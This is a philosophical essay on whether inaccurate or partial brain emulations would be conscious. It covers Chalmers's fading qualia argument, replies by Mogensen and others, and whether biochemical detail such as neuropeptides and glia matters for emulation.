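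Mogensen's positive argument starts from four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between what is and what isn't, or there are borderline cases. He thinks people who accept a broadly scientific view of consciousness should reject the first three. Most scientific theories explain consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely the brain shares information, and there seems to be no reason for a sharp line at any particular degree. He cites Schwitzgebel and Peter Godfrey-Smith for a related argument from evolution. Humans descend from single-celled organisms through billions of years of gradual change, which makes it hard to believe that one generation was conscious and its parents were not.

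Michael Tye is drawn to both sides. A review of his book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains his solution. Tye proposes that all basic particles of matter have a simple consciousness, without content, that is never borderline. A larger system inherits this consciousness if the system's internal representations are "poised" to guide action and thought. The reviewer objects that, as Tye admits, it can be vague whether a system has such representations. The problem of where to draw the line therefore returns.

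The review also gives reasons to doubt the intuition that consciousness is sharp. In the nineteenth century many people would have said that nothing could be borderline alive, because they thought living things contained a vital force. Biologists have since abandoned that idea, and viruses now seem to be borderline cases. The belief that experience must be on or off could similarly come from an old idea of the mind as separate from the body. Geoffrey Hall, whom the review mentions, has explored how vagueness in consciousness could itself prevent anyone from definitely knowing that a case is borderline. If he is right, the lack of clear examples is to be expected.

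The case for borderline consciousness seems stronger, at least for people who think that consciousness depends on something complex in the brain. Simon's argument assumes that zombies are conceivable and that every borderline case must have a description that reveals it as one, and the second assumption isn't obvious. But Schwitzgebel's argument is also conditional on the scientific theories he starts from, and someone who is certain that experience is all or nothing can treat it as a reason to reject those theories.

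Antony takes up this possibility in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006), arguing that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism, dualism and the identity theory, which identifies mental states with brain states, are all false. These theories link consciousness to complex physical or functional properties. This is awkward for anyone who believes both that consciousness is all or nothing and that a perfect emulation would be conscious, because people usually believe the emulation would be conscious on the grounds that experience is linked to complex functional organisation. Mogensen counts Chalmers among the philosophers who think that consciousness has no indeterminate cases. A defender who allows borderline cases avoids this problem but must accept that some emulations might be neither clearly conscious nor clearly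 unconscious.

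## The halfway objection

The halfway objection applies to any view on which some brain emulations are conscious and others are not. Suppose a near-perfect emulation of a woman's brain has a mind, and a useless one, whose signals have nothing to do with hers, has none. Does an emulation halfway between them have a mind? If consciousness stops at an exact error rate, that rate looks arbitrary. If the halfway emulation has half a mind, it is hard to say what half a mind is. A critic can argue that a view that can't explain the halfway case well is probably wrong about the near-perfect emulation too.

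This objection is informal and has no standard name. It resembles the sorites paradox, but the critic doesn't need the premise that every small step is harmless, because she only asks for a description of the halfway case. Even if a theory of vagueness explained why nobody can find the point where a mind ends, she could still wonder whether the halfway emulation would feel anything if someone hurt it.

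### Two halfway cases

"Halfway" can describe two different systems. In a part-replaced brain, half of the neurons are alive and perfectly working chips have replaced the rest. A half-accurate emulation has no living neurons, and each of its parts is only moderately accurate.

Let r be the share of neurons that engineers have replaced, and let e be the error rate of the resulting system, from 0 to 1.

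| System | r | e |
|---|---|---|
| Living brain | 0 | 0 |
| Part-replaced brain | 0.5 | 0 |
| Perfect emulation | 1 | 0 |
| Half-accurate emulation | 1 | 0.5 |
| Useless emulation | 1 | 1 |

A perfect emulation differs from a living brain only in its material, while a useless emulation differs from a perfect one only in its function. A biological naturalist therefore worries about r, and a functionalist worries only about e. The best-known argument about a halfway case concerns only r.

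### The Fading Qualia Argument

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that a perfect silicon copy of a conscious brain would be conscious. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache feels. He assumes the opposite, that a silicon system called Robot could have exactly the same functional organisation as a person and no experience at all, and looks for an absurd consequence.

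The person, whom Mogensen calls Dave, is at a basketball game with a throbbing headache. In the thought experiment, a chip replaces one of his neurons. Tiny transducers convert the electrical and chemical signals that reach the chip into digital ones, and convert the chip's output back into signals that the neighbouring neurons can use. When a second chip replaces an adjacent neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, with no transducers between them. The replacements continue until no neurons are left and Dave has become a copy of Robot. Every chip does exactly what its neuron did, so Dave's behaviour never changes.

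Dave's experience is rich at the start and, by assumption, absent at the end. It must either vanish suddenly along the way or fade.

If Dave's experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip would eliminate a whole field of experience. Someone could then make the basketball game blink in and out of his experience by swapping the neuron and chip back and forth. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because no known fundamental law contains such a jump and any particular place for it would be arbitrary. He points out that even when a tiny change affects a physical system drastically, the quantity in question still passes through the values in between. Experience that behaved this way would still fade, but over a very small range of changes.

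To test the idea that experience fades, Chalmers considers Joe, who is halfway between Dave and Robot. Where Dave sees bright red uniforms, hears a loud crowd and has a headache, Joe would perhaps see tepid pink, hear a distant rumble and feel a mild twinge. But Joe's functional organisation is the same as Dave's, so he exclaims at the bright uniforms and complains about the noise. If judging is a functional process, he also sincerely judges that the colours are bright. Joe would then be awake, sane and attentive, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences and unable ever to find out. Chalmers thinks that nothing we know about conscious beings supports such a mismatch between experience and judgement. He concludes that Joe's experience is probably as rich as Dave's and that Robot is conscious too.

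In Searle's version, the patient realises midway through the process that he is going blind. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could correspond to this horror, because the surviving neurons are doing just what they would have done if he were enjoying the game, and Searle surely doesn't think the chips are having the new thoughts.

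Chalmers does not claim to have proved his conclusion. An opponent can still reject it, but she then has to accept either that experience fades unnoticed or that it vanishes when a single neuron is replaced.

### Could Joe be so wrong?

People are sometimes badly wrong about their own experience. In Anton syndrome, patients who are blind because of damage to the brain's visual areas insist that they can see. Joe would be in much the same position if surgeons replaced only his visual neurons and his visual experience disappeared. Mogensen argues that Chalmers therefore needs to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is harder to accept than a real condition.

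Chalmers answers that people who deny their blindness form beliefs in a faulty way and make things up. Joe, by contrast, talks sensibly and draws reasonable conclusions, and his cognitive processes work as well as Dave's.

The philosopher Ned Block, who defends a biological theory of consciousness, disputes this. When Joe examines his own experience, he gets the wrong answer every time, which looks like a malfunction. Chalmers says Joe isn't malfunctioning, because he is functionally identical to Dave. Block objects that this begs the question, since it assumes that functional organisation alone determines whether a mind is working properly. Mogensen agrees that the argument has a gap. But he thinks something bizarre is obviously going on in Joe's case, and wouldn't be surprised if someone found a way to repair the argument.

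Chalmers's companion argument, about "dancing" qualia, makes the supposed absurdity more vivid. Surgeons install a silicon duplicate of a small circuit in a woman's visual system, along with a switch for alternating between the neurons and the chip. If the neurons produced an experience of red and the chip one of blue, flipping the switch would make an apple change colour before her eyes. Yet she would notice nothing, because the rest of her brain would receive the same signals either way. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd. He thinks introspection could easily miss a real difference in experience if the signals passing from the back of the brain to the front were exactly the same.

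Schwitzgebel's point seems right, because introspection takes place in the brain and can only work with the signals it receives. But someone who accepts it loses a good reason to trust her own reports. Chalmers observes that the molecules in everyone's neurons are constantly changing without affecting what the neurons do. If experience could change unnoticed whenever the material did, anyone's experience of colour might be changing now.

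### Mogensen's reply

Mogensen tries to resist the Fading Qualia Argument without saying that Joe is wrong about an experience he is having. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a brain, and the same pattern in another material doesn't count. As chips replace Dave's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still a pattern of *brain* activity. By the time Dave has become Joe, there may be no fact about whether it is. It would then be neither true nor false that Joe has Dave's vivid experience, but definitely false that he has any other experience, such as one of tepid pink.

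He compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the bronze with gold, one tiny piece at a time. At some stage it is indeterminate whether the pedestal still holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it certainly holds no bronze of anyone else.

If Mogensen is right, experience never becomes dull on the way from Dave to Robot, and it isn't true of any particular neuron that replacing it ended the experience. Joe may still claim to be definitely conscious when he isn't. But anyone who thinks Robot is unconscious has already accepted that Robot makes a worse mistake. Chalmers's principle is about how well *conscious* beings know their own experience, and nobody has a set of undisputed borderline cases from which to learn how reliable reports from such beings are.

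This reply doesn't suit epistemicists, who think vague words have hidden sharp boundaries. For them, one particular neuron does end Dave's experience. Mogensen offers them an analogy with handwriting. Someone repeatedly writes "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks", pressing more lightly each time, until the pencil leaves no sentence on the paper. The writing gets fainter, but it describes the socks as brightly coloured for as long as there is a sentence. In the same way, the physical basis of an experience might degrade while the experience continues to present bright colours until it suddenly ends, which would be no stranger than the pencil ceasing to leave a sentence.

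The order of replacement causes more trouble. If surgeons replace the visual neurons first, Joe would presumably lose his visual experience and keep the rest. He would then be conscious but badly wrong about what he experiences, as Chalmers said. To avoid this, Mogensen needs a kind of holism on which each part of an experience is conscious only because it belongs to a conscious whole. Sight, hearing and pain would then be present together, absent together or indeterminate together. He argues that ordinary blindness is not a counterexample, because a blind person's brain activity forms a whole that contains no visual information. In Joe's case, the chips still supply that information.

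In a March 2024 working paper, Mogensen called his reliance on holism the greatest weakness of the reply and said he went back and forth on whether to believe it. The version published in *Synthese* in 2025 omits both remarks and describes holism as plausible but controversial. It also argues that Chalmers can't easily object to holism, because he accepts a form of it himself. Others reject holism because they think activity confined to the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But the paper argues that such activity may be unavailable for report, which gives them a reason to doubt the claim about introspection on which Chalmers's argument depends.

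Mogensen's reply is consistent, but holism has a strange consequence. If chips replaced enough of a man's visual neurons, it could become indeterminate whether he still felt his headache, even though every neuron involved in the headache was alive and working normally. Many people will find this as hard to accept as the claim that Joe experiences tepid pink.

### Why inaccurate parts are different

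Chalmers's argument depends on the chips being perfect. Joe's case seems absurd because his experience changes while everything he says, thinks and does stays the same.

Chalmers accepts that experience fades in ordinary life, but when it does, the person's functioning changes too. A man falling asleep does not believe he is wide awake and having intense experiences. A dog's colour experience is presumably poorer than a person's, and a dog can also tell fewer colours apart. If a half-accurate emulation had dim experience, it would be more like the sleepy man or the dog than like Joe.

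If the woman with a switch in her visual system has an inaccurate chip, flipping the switch changes the signals that the rest of her brain receives. She may say that the apple looks dull, or reach for it and miss, and she may notice the change. If thousands of inaccurate circuits took over at once, she might have a seizure, or her brain might stop working altogether. Chalmers's setup excludes all these effects.

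The critic therefore can't use Chalmers's argument to show that faded experience in a half-accurate emulation would be absurd, and the defender can't use it to show that such an emulation has full experience.

Asking the emulation wouldn't settle the matter either. Joe's judgements carry some weight because his reasoning is as good as Dave's, but a half-accurate emulation has errors in the parts that monitor and describe its experience. Like a patient with Anton syndrome, it might claim to see when it has no visual experience, or it might deny a pain that it has.

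### Four answers for a half-accurate emulation

Suppose engineers emulate the brain of a woman named Ruth and give the emulation a simulated body. Each model neuron accounts for half the variance in what the matching neuron in Ruth's brain would have done. When the engineers simulate a hot pan touching one hand, the emulation pulls the hand away late, says "hot" in a slurred voice, can't say which hand was touched, and a minute later has forgotten that it happened.

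Parts this inaccurate might not produce anything so orderly. If the errors compounded, the network could stop firing or go into something like a seizure, and few people would then insist that it was conscious. The halfway objection is difficult only if the emulation still partly works, so we will assume it does.

#### A different mind

The emulation may have a complete mind that isn't much like Ruth's. Its accuracy measures how closely it resembles her, and a poor likeness can still be complete, just as a clumsy translation of a novel is still a whole novel. On this view, the pan causes a real pain, which might be duller or sharper than Ruth's would have been, and the slurring and forgetting are impairments like those of a person with brain damage.

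This is most convincing when the errors are stable. A model neuron that always responds too weakly still responds in a definite way, and a network of such neurons has a definite organisation of its own. But a useless emulation may also have a definite organisation, and presumably not every organisation supports a mind. The defender still has to say how bad the emulation can get before there is no mind at all.

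#### Less experience

Perhaps the emulation has less experience than Ruth would have had. The burn might feel fainter, or the emulation might no longer feel the difference between a burn and a scratch. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, describes a less obvious possibility, in which the pain feels exactly the same but there is less of it.

Bostrom assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious. He first argues that two identical brains in the same painful state contain two pains. If they contained only one, copying a brain in agony wouldn't be wrong. On that view, if the universe is infinite, nobody could ever add to the world's pain, because exact copies of every possible human brain state probably exist somewhere already. He then argues that the number of experiences needn't be a whole number.

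Bostrom's example is a computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each gate follows this rule 95 per cent of the time and otherwise gives a random output. If the random output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, it will be right half the time, so the gate will be right 97.5 per cent of the time overall. The chance that 1,000 gate operations are all correct is 0.975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion. Bostrom says such a machine will usually not even mimic the program it is meant to run.

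He is interested in the rare run in which it does. One simple case is a machine in which each gate contains a working mechanism that a chance device can disable. If the device happened not to disable any gates, the machine really ran the program. If it disabled some gates and their random outputs happened to be right, the machine only appeared to run it.

But suppose the gates have no reliable mechanism inside them, so their outputs depend on chance. Imagine lucky runs on a series of machines, each with slightly chancier gates than the last. At one end the machine really runs the program, and at the other it matches the program purely by coincidence. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience stops at some exact degree of chanciness between them. He concludes that a lucky run could produce, for example, 0.85 of a mind. There would be less pain in the sense that there is less pain when one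 person suffers than when two do.

Bostrom's argument doesn't show that Ruth's half-accurate emulation has half a unit of pain. His fractions apply to runs that match the intended program exactly, and the emulation's behaviour doesn't match Ruth's. If its errors are systematic and its hardware is reliable, it is faithfully running a different program. On Bostrom's assumptions, it would have one full unit of whatever experience that program produces, if any. His view therefore implies that any mind the emulation has is different from Ruth's, at least for systematic errors.

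Random errors are harder to classify. Living synapses also behave randomly, and nobody concludes from this that Ruth herself was only a fraction of a mind. A follower of Bostrom could say that a brain's normal noise is part of its program and that only extra noise reduces the quantity of experience, but would then need a principled way to tell the two apart.

Philosophers have not settled whether this kind of quantity makes sense. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists a similar question as open, namely whether pains of the same intensity could differ in how conscious they are.

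#### No fact of the matter

There may be no fact about whether the emulation feels the burn. Bostrom mentions indeterminacy as an alternative to fractional minds. Mogensen cites Peter Carruthers, who identifies consciousness with the broadcasting of information throughout a mind. Carruthers argues that it may be indeterminate whether a particular animal has the right kind of broadcasting system. In Ruth's emulation, the signal from the hand reached speech and movement but apparently not lasting memory. There might be no fact about whether it spread widely enough to count as broadcast.

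Mogensen could say that Joe definitely has no experience other than Dave's, because Joe's pattern of activity is the same as Dave's. But the emulation's pattern differs from Ruth's, so whether it feels anything and what it feels might both be indeterminate.

#### A threshold

Finally, an emulation may be either above or below a threshold for consciousness. Chalmers thought it would be arbitrary for consciousness to disappear suddenly, but he was discussing a series of changes that leave the system's functioning the same. As an emulation becomes less accurate, its functioning does change, and it may change abruptly at some point.

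In a paper that Mogensen discusses, Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez (2024) give a mathematical illustration. They let H be the vividness of a person's experience and L a quantity that depends on the number of active neurons, and suppose that H changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Vividness settles where the right-hand side is zero. Apart from H = 0, this happens when H⁴ − H² = L, and the stable solution is

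H² = ½[1 + √(1 + 4L)]

When L is 0, vividness settles at 1. As L falls to −0.25, vividness falls to about 0.71. If L falls any further, the expression under the root becomes negative and H can settle only at zero. A vivid experience can therefore dim by less than a third before its vividness drops to zero.

If accuracy played the role of L, Ruth's emulation would feel either a fairly vivid burn or nothing. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience obeys an equation like this. He also notes that H still passes through the values between 0.71 and zero as it falls, so experience in the model does fade, and perhaps not quickly. The fading matters less for an inaccurate emulation, since a brief fading that accompanies a breakdown in function is no more puzzling than falling asleep. The lack of evidence is a serious problem. But the equation shows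 that a threshold doesn't have to be an arbitrary addition to the laws of nature.

#### Choosing between them

An overall accuracy of 50 per cent doesn't determine which answer is right. If Ruth's emulation has stable errors and its information still spreads normally, it seems best described as a different mind. If the errors have left only a few parts communicating, it may be a borderline case. If its activity keeps collapsing, it may have fallen below a threshold.

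However, a defender has to accept at least one of three things: degrees of experience, borderline cases or a threshold. Otherwise, the sorites argument would imply that the useless emulation has a full mind too. The halfway objection is a good argument against anyone who rejects all three.

The objection is much weaker against a near-perfect emulation. Nobody can say exactly when a woman under anaesthetic stopped being conscious, or whether there was an exact moment, but that is no reason to doubt that she was conscious before she was given it.

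### How to treat a faulty emulation

The middle case matters in practice because engineers would probably build many poor emulations before a good one. If any emulation can suffer, some of these early ones might.

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) regards the moral status of emulated animals as uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy, so that researchers would assume a virtual mouse might have the mental life of a real one and treat it accordingly. This is a sensible starting point, but the analogy gets weaker as the emulation gets less accurate. A half-accurate mouse might feel less than a real mouse. But if an error kept its pain circuits active all the time, it might also suffer in ways that no healthy mouse does, and treating it as well as a real mouse would not be enough.

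If the emulation has a different or impaired mind, its inaccuracy is no excuse for hurting it. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On that view, a burn matters because of how it feels to the emulation, whether or not it would have felt the same to Ruth. In *Do No Harm Policy for Minds in Other Substrates*, Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2019) extend the medical rule "do no harm" to minds that don't run on brains.

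The other answers lead to different advice. If Bostrom is right about quantity, half a unit of pain is presumably half as bad as a whole one, and engineers would need to estimate the fraction. If the emulation is below a threshold, nothing the engineers do can cause it pain. If there is no fact about whether it is in pain, further research can't settle the question, and people will have to decide how much weight to give borderline pain.

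Engineers won't know which of these is true, so they have to act on probabilities. Suppose they put the chance that emulations like Ruth's feel pain at one in five, and they plan to test 50 versions for an hour each with the simulated pan. The expected amount of pain is 0.2 × 50, or 10 hours. But the versions are so similar that probably either all of them feel it or none do, so the actual total would probably be either zero or 50 hours. Testing the reflex with a simulated tap on the hand would take almost no extra effort and avoid most of the risk.

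It is harder to decide what to do with a faulty emulation once the tests are over. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's view that it would be wrong to pull the plug on an emulation if it would be wrong to do so to a human in a similar condition. He worries that laboratories could end up with many emulated "patients" that use a lot of resources, have no realistic chance of a cure and no longer help improve the technology.

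A laboratory, unlike a hospital, could save the state of Ruth's emulation, switch it off, and restart it if engineers learned how to correct its errors. The emulation would feel no pain while it was off. Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that people can stop emulations, delete them and restore them from backups. He thinks death is usually bad partly because it permanently ends a person's experience and identity, and stopping an emulation need not do that. But correcting the errors would change the emulation, and if it already had a mind of its own, it might not want to become more like Ruth.

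## Whether fine biochemical structure matters

Engineers can correct an emulation's errors only if they know what they have left out. Critics often object that an emulation would leave out the brain's fine biochemistry. They make three claims with this objection, and the claims have quite different consequences.

Many neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes and that most network models ignore. A critic may make only the omission claim, that biochemistry has functions these models leave out, and conclude that modellers should add nitric oxide. Another may make the no-substitute claim, that no chip or program could ever do exactly what nitric oxide does in living tissue. The living-matter claim is that an emulation that reproduced every effect of nitric oxide, and of everything else in the brain, would still have no experience, because it would not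 be alive.

Let e again be an emulation's error and C(e) how conscious it is. If the omission claim is true, e may be larger than the modeller's tests suggest, but she can measure the extra error and reduce it. The no-substitute claim implies that e can't fall below some positive minimum. The living-matter claim implies that C(0) is zero, so even an emulation with no error would not be conscious.

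It is easy to confuse an objection to digital consciousness with a claim about which programs could produce it. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, sort 14 objections to conscious computers by how much each would rule out. They note that someone who denies that spikes explain everything the brain does may be making either point.

### Signals outside the wiring

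The roundworm *C. elegans* provides good evidence for the omission claim because biologists have known its wiring longer than any other animal's. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, used light to activate one neuron at a time in the heads of 113 worms while recording activity in the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, activating one neuron reliably affected the other.

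They then built a model to predict the responses from the wiring diagram. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, inferred from gene expression whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and used standard assumptions about timing. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. Over all pairs, however, the model's R² was below zero, which means it did worse than predicting the average response every time. Even when Randi and colleagues chose the strength and sign of every wired connection to match the data, the fit was still poor.

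Part of the mismatch came from signals that bypass the wiring. Neurons release neuropeptides and some other transmitters from small packets called dense-core vesicles. They can drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptors. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that couldn't release these chemicals normally. A smaller share of the mutants' neurons affected one another, and the wiring model fitted the mutants better than it fitted normal worms, though still poorly.

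The neuron RID, for example, has few outgoing connections, all weak. The wiring model predicted that activating it would not affect three other types of neuron, but in normal worms all three responded strongly. These types have receptors for peptides that RID makes, and their responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons with a clear connection in normal worms and clearly none in the mutants. These signals travelled about as fast as the rest, so neuropeptides do more than slowly change a worm's general state.

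Some of the mismatch may have other causes. The wiring model's assumptions could be wrong, and the genetic changes that made the recordings possible also made the worms sluggish. Randi and colleagues add that peptides may work unusually well in such a small animal, because they spread by diffusion. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so a peptide that takes a tenth of a second to spread 10 micrometres would take about 17 minutes to spread a millimetre.

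Measuring the error rate of single neurons would not reveal this kind of omission, because every model neuron could respond perfectly to its wired inputs while the network still missed the signals from RID. But modellers can repair this omission. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of which neurons could signal to each other through peptides, based on anatomy, gene expression and tests of which peptides bind to which receptors. Modellers can also activate simulated neurons one at a time and compare the results with Randi's measurements, as *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* does for a core group of neurons involved in movement.

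### Dendrites, glia and electric fields

There is also strong evidence that dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its input, do more than add up signals. The NMDA receptors that made Beniaguev's simulated cell hard to imitate are on its dendrites, and a large enough network can learn how they affect spikes at the cell body. But in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) points out that a dendrite can also produce local spikes that release neurotransmitter nearby and rarely affect the rest of the cell. A network trained on spikes at the cell body could therefore predict them perfectly and still omit some of the neuron's output.

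The evidence on glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, is more mixed. Neurons can't survive without them. Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes, a common type of glial cell, directly controlled how fruit flies reacted to chemicals and startling events. Some experiments on slices of mammalian brain indicate that glutamate from astrocytes affects nearby neurons, but she calls these results only suggestive. A human emulation will probably need to include glia in some form, but nobody knows in how much detail.

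Electric fields are the most doubtful case. Active neurons produce fields that can influence when their neighbours fire, an effect called ephaptic coupling. Campero and colleagues describe bolder proposals. Earl Miller's laboratory found that the neurons holding a memory vary from trial to trial, and Miller argues that the stable part of the memory is in the electric field. The biologist Johnjoe McFadden thinks that consciousness is in the brain's electromagnetic field, and predicts that conventional computers will never be conscious.

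However, neurons that fire together also produce a stronger field, so the field could be a by-product of the activity that holds the memory. To find out, experimenters would need to change the field without changing the signals at synapses. If fields do affect how neurons fire, modellers could calculate them from the simulated neurons' currents and include that effect. That would not satisfy McFadden, who thinks the physical field is necessary.

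### Whether anything else could do exactly the same job

Cao questions whether the chip in Chalmers's thought experiment could exist. A neuron does much more than turn incoming spikes into outgoing ones. The chip would have to detect many chemicals at many places, react differently depending on its history, and constantly change its own connections. It would have to do all this at the right speed, because many mental processes depend on timing.

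Cao attributes this complexity to evolution. As brains evolved, new functions came to depend on old ones, sometimes by accident. Cells use ATP to carry energy, for example, but neurons and astrocytes also use it as a signal. Engineers therefore can't easily replace the part of a neuron that processes information and discard the part that keeps it alive. Cao concludes that philosophers have been far too confident that very different materials could produce the same mental states.

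Cao does not argue that a perfect copy in silicon would be unconscious. She says her whole discussion of neuron replacement is compatible with Chalmers's principle, since the principle is only conditional. She is also agnostic, or even optimistic, about machines that match a narrow human ability under restricted conditions. An emulation might recognise faces just as the original did, even if no machine could reproduce everything else in the original's mental life.

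Campero and colleagues classify arguments like Cao's as practical challenges, which make digital consciousness unlikely but not impossible. Cao thinks that some of the obstacles come from the laws of nature, not just from the limits of engineering. Campero and colleagues illustrate how chemistry could be an obstacle with a silicon duplicate of a person. If it breathed oxygen, it would exhale silicon dioxide (sand).

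*Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016), a paper by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith that Cao's discussions influenced, starts with the physics of cells. Inside a cell, water molecules strike each large molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. Living systems also change just by operating, whereas engineers design computers so that running a program alters the hardware as little as possible.

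Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer could really perceive, learn and remember in a broad sense. It would share the coarse-grained functions of a brain but not the fine-grained ones, such as signalling between cells or the way each cell maintains itself. He argues that as silicon parts replaced a person's neurons, her brain would work more and more differently and her behaviour would change too, at least in details such as timing. Chalmers assumes in his argument that both stay the same. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we have no reason to think the resulting system would have experience like ours, though he doesn't claim to show that it would have none.

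In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails to connect metabolism with experience, largely because metabolism is modular. If its parts are fairly separate, a modeller might be able to leave out the ones that only keep the cell alive.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), gives an example from electronics of function that depends on material. Adrian Thompson used simulated natural selection to configure chips for various tasks. Some of the resulting circuits worked only because of where their components were relative to the power supply, and others depended on the temperature of the room. Nobody could have expected these designs to work on a different chip. But an engineer could have built an ordinary circuit to do the same tasks.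 The example supports Cao if consciousness depends on exactly how a brain works, and her opponents if it depends only on the job the brain does.

Seth also cites an argument about energy. Software can move from one computer to another because the hardware constantly corrects small errors, which uses power. Brains use so little power that they probably don't work this way. If they compute at all, he suggests, their computations may be "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them. However, this shows at most that a brain doesn't run portable software. An engineer might still imitate it on a computer, using much more energy.

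### Whether a close approximation is enough

A defender of emulation can accept that nothing else does exactly what a neuron does and reply that a close approximation may be enough. Exact duplication is a very strict standard. Cao remarks that the colour of the brain has no function, yet probably no set of green materials could duplicate everything a brain does. But if a dye turned a woman's brain green and very slightly changed how her neurons fired, nobody would conclude that she had lost consciousness.

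An emulation can meet Sandberg and Bostrom's standard without being exact, because a living brain wouldn't repeat itself exactly either. This also answers Seth's warning that a simulation of the brain might not be exact because digital computers can only approximate some processes, including continuous and chaotic ones.

Godfrey-Smith anticipates this kind of reply and doubts that a computer could be close enough. How close an emulation is depends on which functions count. A good emulation that calculates only spikes may be very close to a brain in its spikes, but it is not close at all if the chemical reactions by which each neuron maintains itself also count. Anyone who measures closeness by spikes alone, without arguing for that choice, assumes the point in dispute.

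Suppose the defender tested whether spikes are the right measure by giving people a drug that altered one of the brain's chemical processes but left all its spikes unchanged. If these people reported no change in experience, that would not show that the process doesn't matter to experience. People report their experiences by moving muscles, and spikes control muscles, so with the same spikes they would have given the same report whatever they felt.

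The reply therefore refutes the argument that an emulation can't be conscious merely because it can't be exact. But to show that an emulation with nearly the right spikes would be conscious, the defender needs a separate reason to think that experience depends on the coarser functions.

### The cost of a finer simulation

Functionalists also reply that engineers can make a simulation as detailed as necessary. *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"* (Parra, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they can't. Parra compares a brain simulation to a model of flowing water. A model that ignores individual atoms can predict the flow, but not what happens when someone heats the water to an extreme temperature or fires a beam of electrons through it. He thinks that reproducing everything a physical system does would require simulating it at the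 deepest level, which in some cases would take longer than the age of the universe.

A rough calculation supports him on the amount of computation required. A human brain contains about 10²⁶ atoms, and programs that simulate molecules typically advance about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step. Simulating one second of brain activity would therefore take 5 × 10¹⁴ steps, or 5 × 10⁴⁰ updates of single atoms. Even if each update took only one operation, a computer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need over a quadrillion years, about 100,000 times the age of the universe.

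But some biochemical processes may need little enough computation to include. Seth argues that a replacement for neurons would have to detect nitric oxide at an infeasible number of places, even if both the gas and the places were simulated. A brain of 1.2 litres can be divided into 1.2 trillion cubes, each 10 micrometres wide. A program that updates the concentration of nitric oxide in each cube a thousand times a second, at 100 operations per update, needs about 10¹⁷ operations for each second of brain activity, which the same computer could do in a tenth of a second.

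Finer detail takes much more computation. With cubes one micrometre wide, there would be a thousand times as many cubes, and the program would need about a hundred times as many steps because the gas crosses a smaller cube sooner. Each second of brain activity would then take the computer more than three hours. This is slow but possible, and it covers only one chemical. Getting the data would be harder, because modellers would need to know where each neuron makes nitric oxide and how each one responds to it.

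Parra's other objection is that speed matters. He gives the example of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds instead of milliseconds. That delay is a serious fault on a real road. If the car and the road are both simulated, however, the program can slow them down together, and the car will stop in time. An emulation with a simulated body could run slowly in the same way. Parra replies that this gives the simulation unlimited time, which may not help at the finest levels of detail.

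He also mentions xenon. Some forms of this gas have nuclear spin, a quantum property, and are much less effective as anaesthetics than the forms without it. This may show that a quantum property can affect consciousness. But to reproduce the result, an emulator might only need to know how strongly each form acts on neurons, without simulating the spin.

Mitchell Porter, who commented on the post, is sympathetic to the idea that consciousness has a special physical basis. But he argued that a neuron's hidden complexity doesn't challenge the computational theory of mind and only requires a somewhat finer simulation. Parra answered that if consciousness is a particular substance, any emulation that leaves out the finer levels is, by definition, not that substance. This is a different argument from the one about missing detail, because adding detail to a program doesn't turn it into a different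 substance. If Parra is right about what consciousness is, even a perfect simulation would not be conscious.

### Simulation and duplication

Searle considered a case very close to emulation in his 1980 article "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He imagined a program that simulates every neural firing in a Chinese speaker's brain as she reads a story and answers questions about it. He then replaced the computer with a man who operates a system of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. The man follows instructions about which valves to turn, and the correct Chinese answers come out of the pipes. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

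Searle concluded that such a system copies the brain's pattern of firings but not its power to cause mental states, which he expected to depend on biochemistry as much as lactation and photosynthesis do. The example is about understanding, but he thought the same was true of consciousness, so on his view more accurate pipes would not produce either one.

The argument relies on an intuition about pipes, and similar intuitions about brains are misleading. The philosopher Leibniz imagined walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill, and seeing only parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Godfrey-Smith thinks this picture misleads people because cells are nothing like mills, and it is hard to intuit what the processes inside them can do. Yet those processes do produce experience. Since people can't tell that neurons produce a mind just by imagining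 them, the same exercise can't rule out a mind made of pipes.

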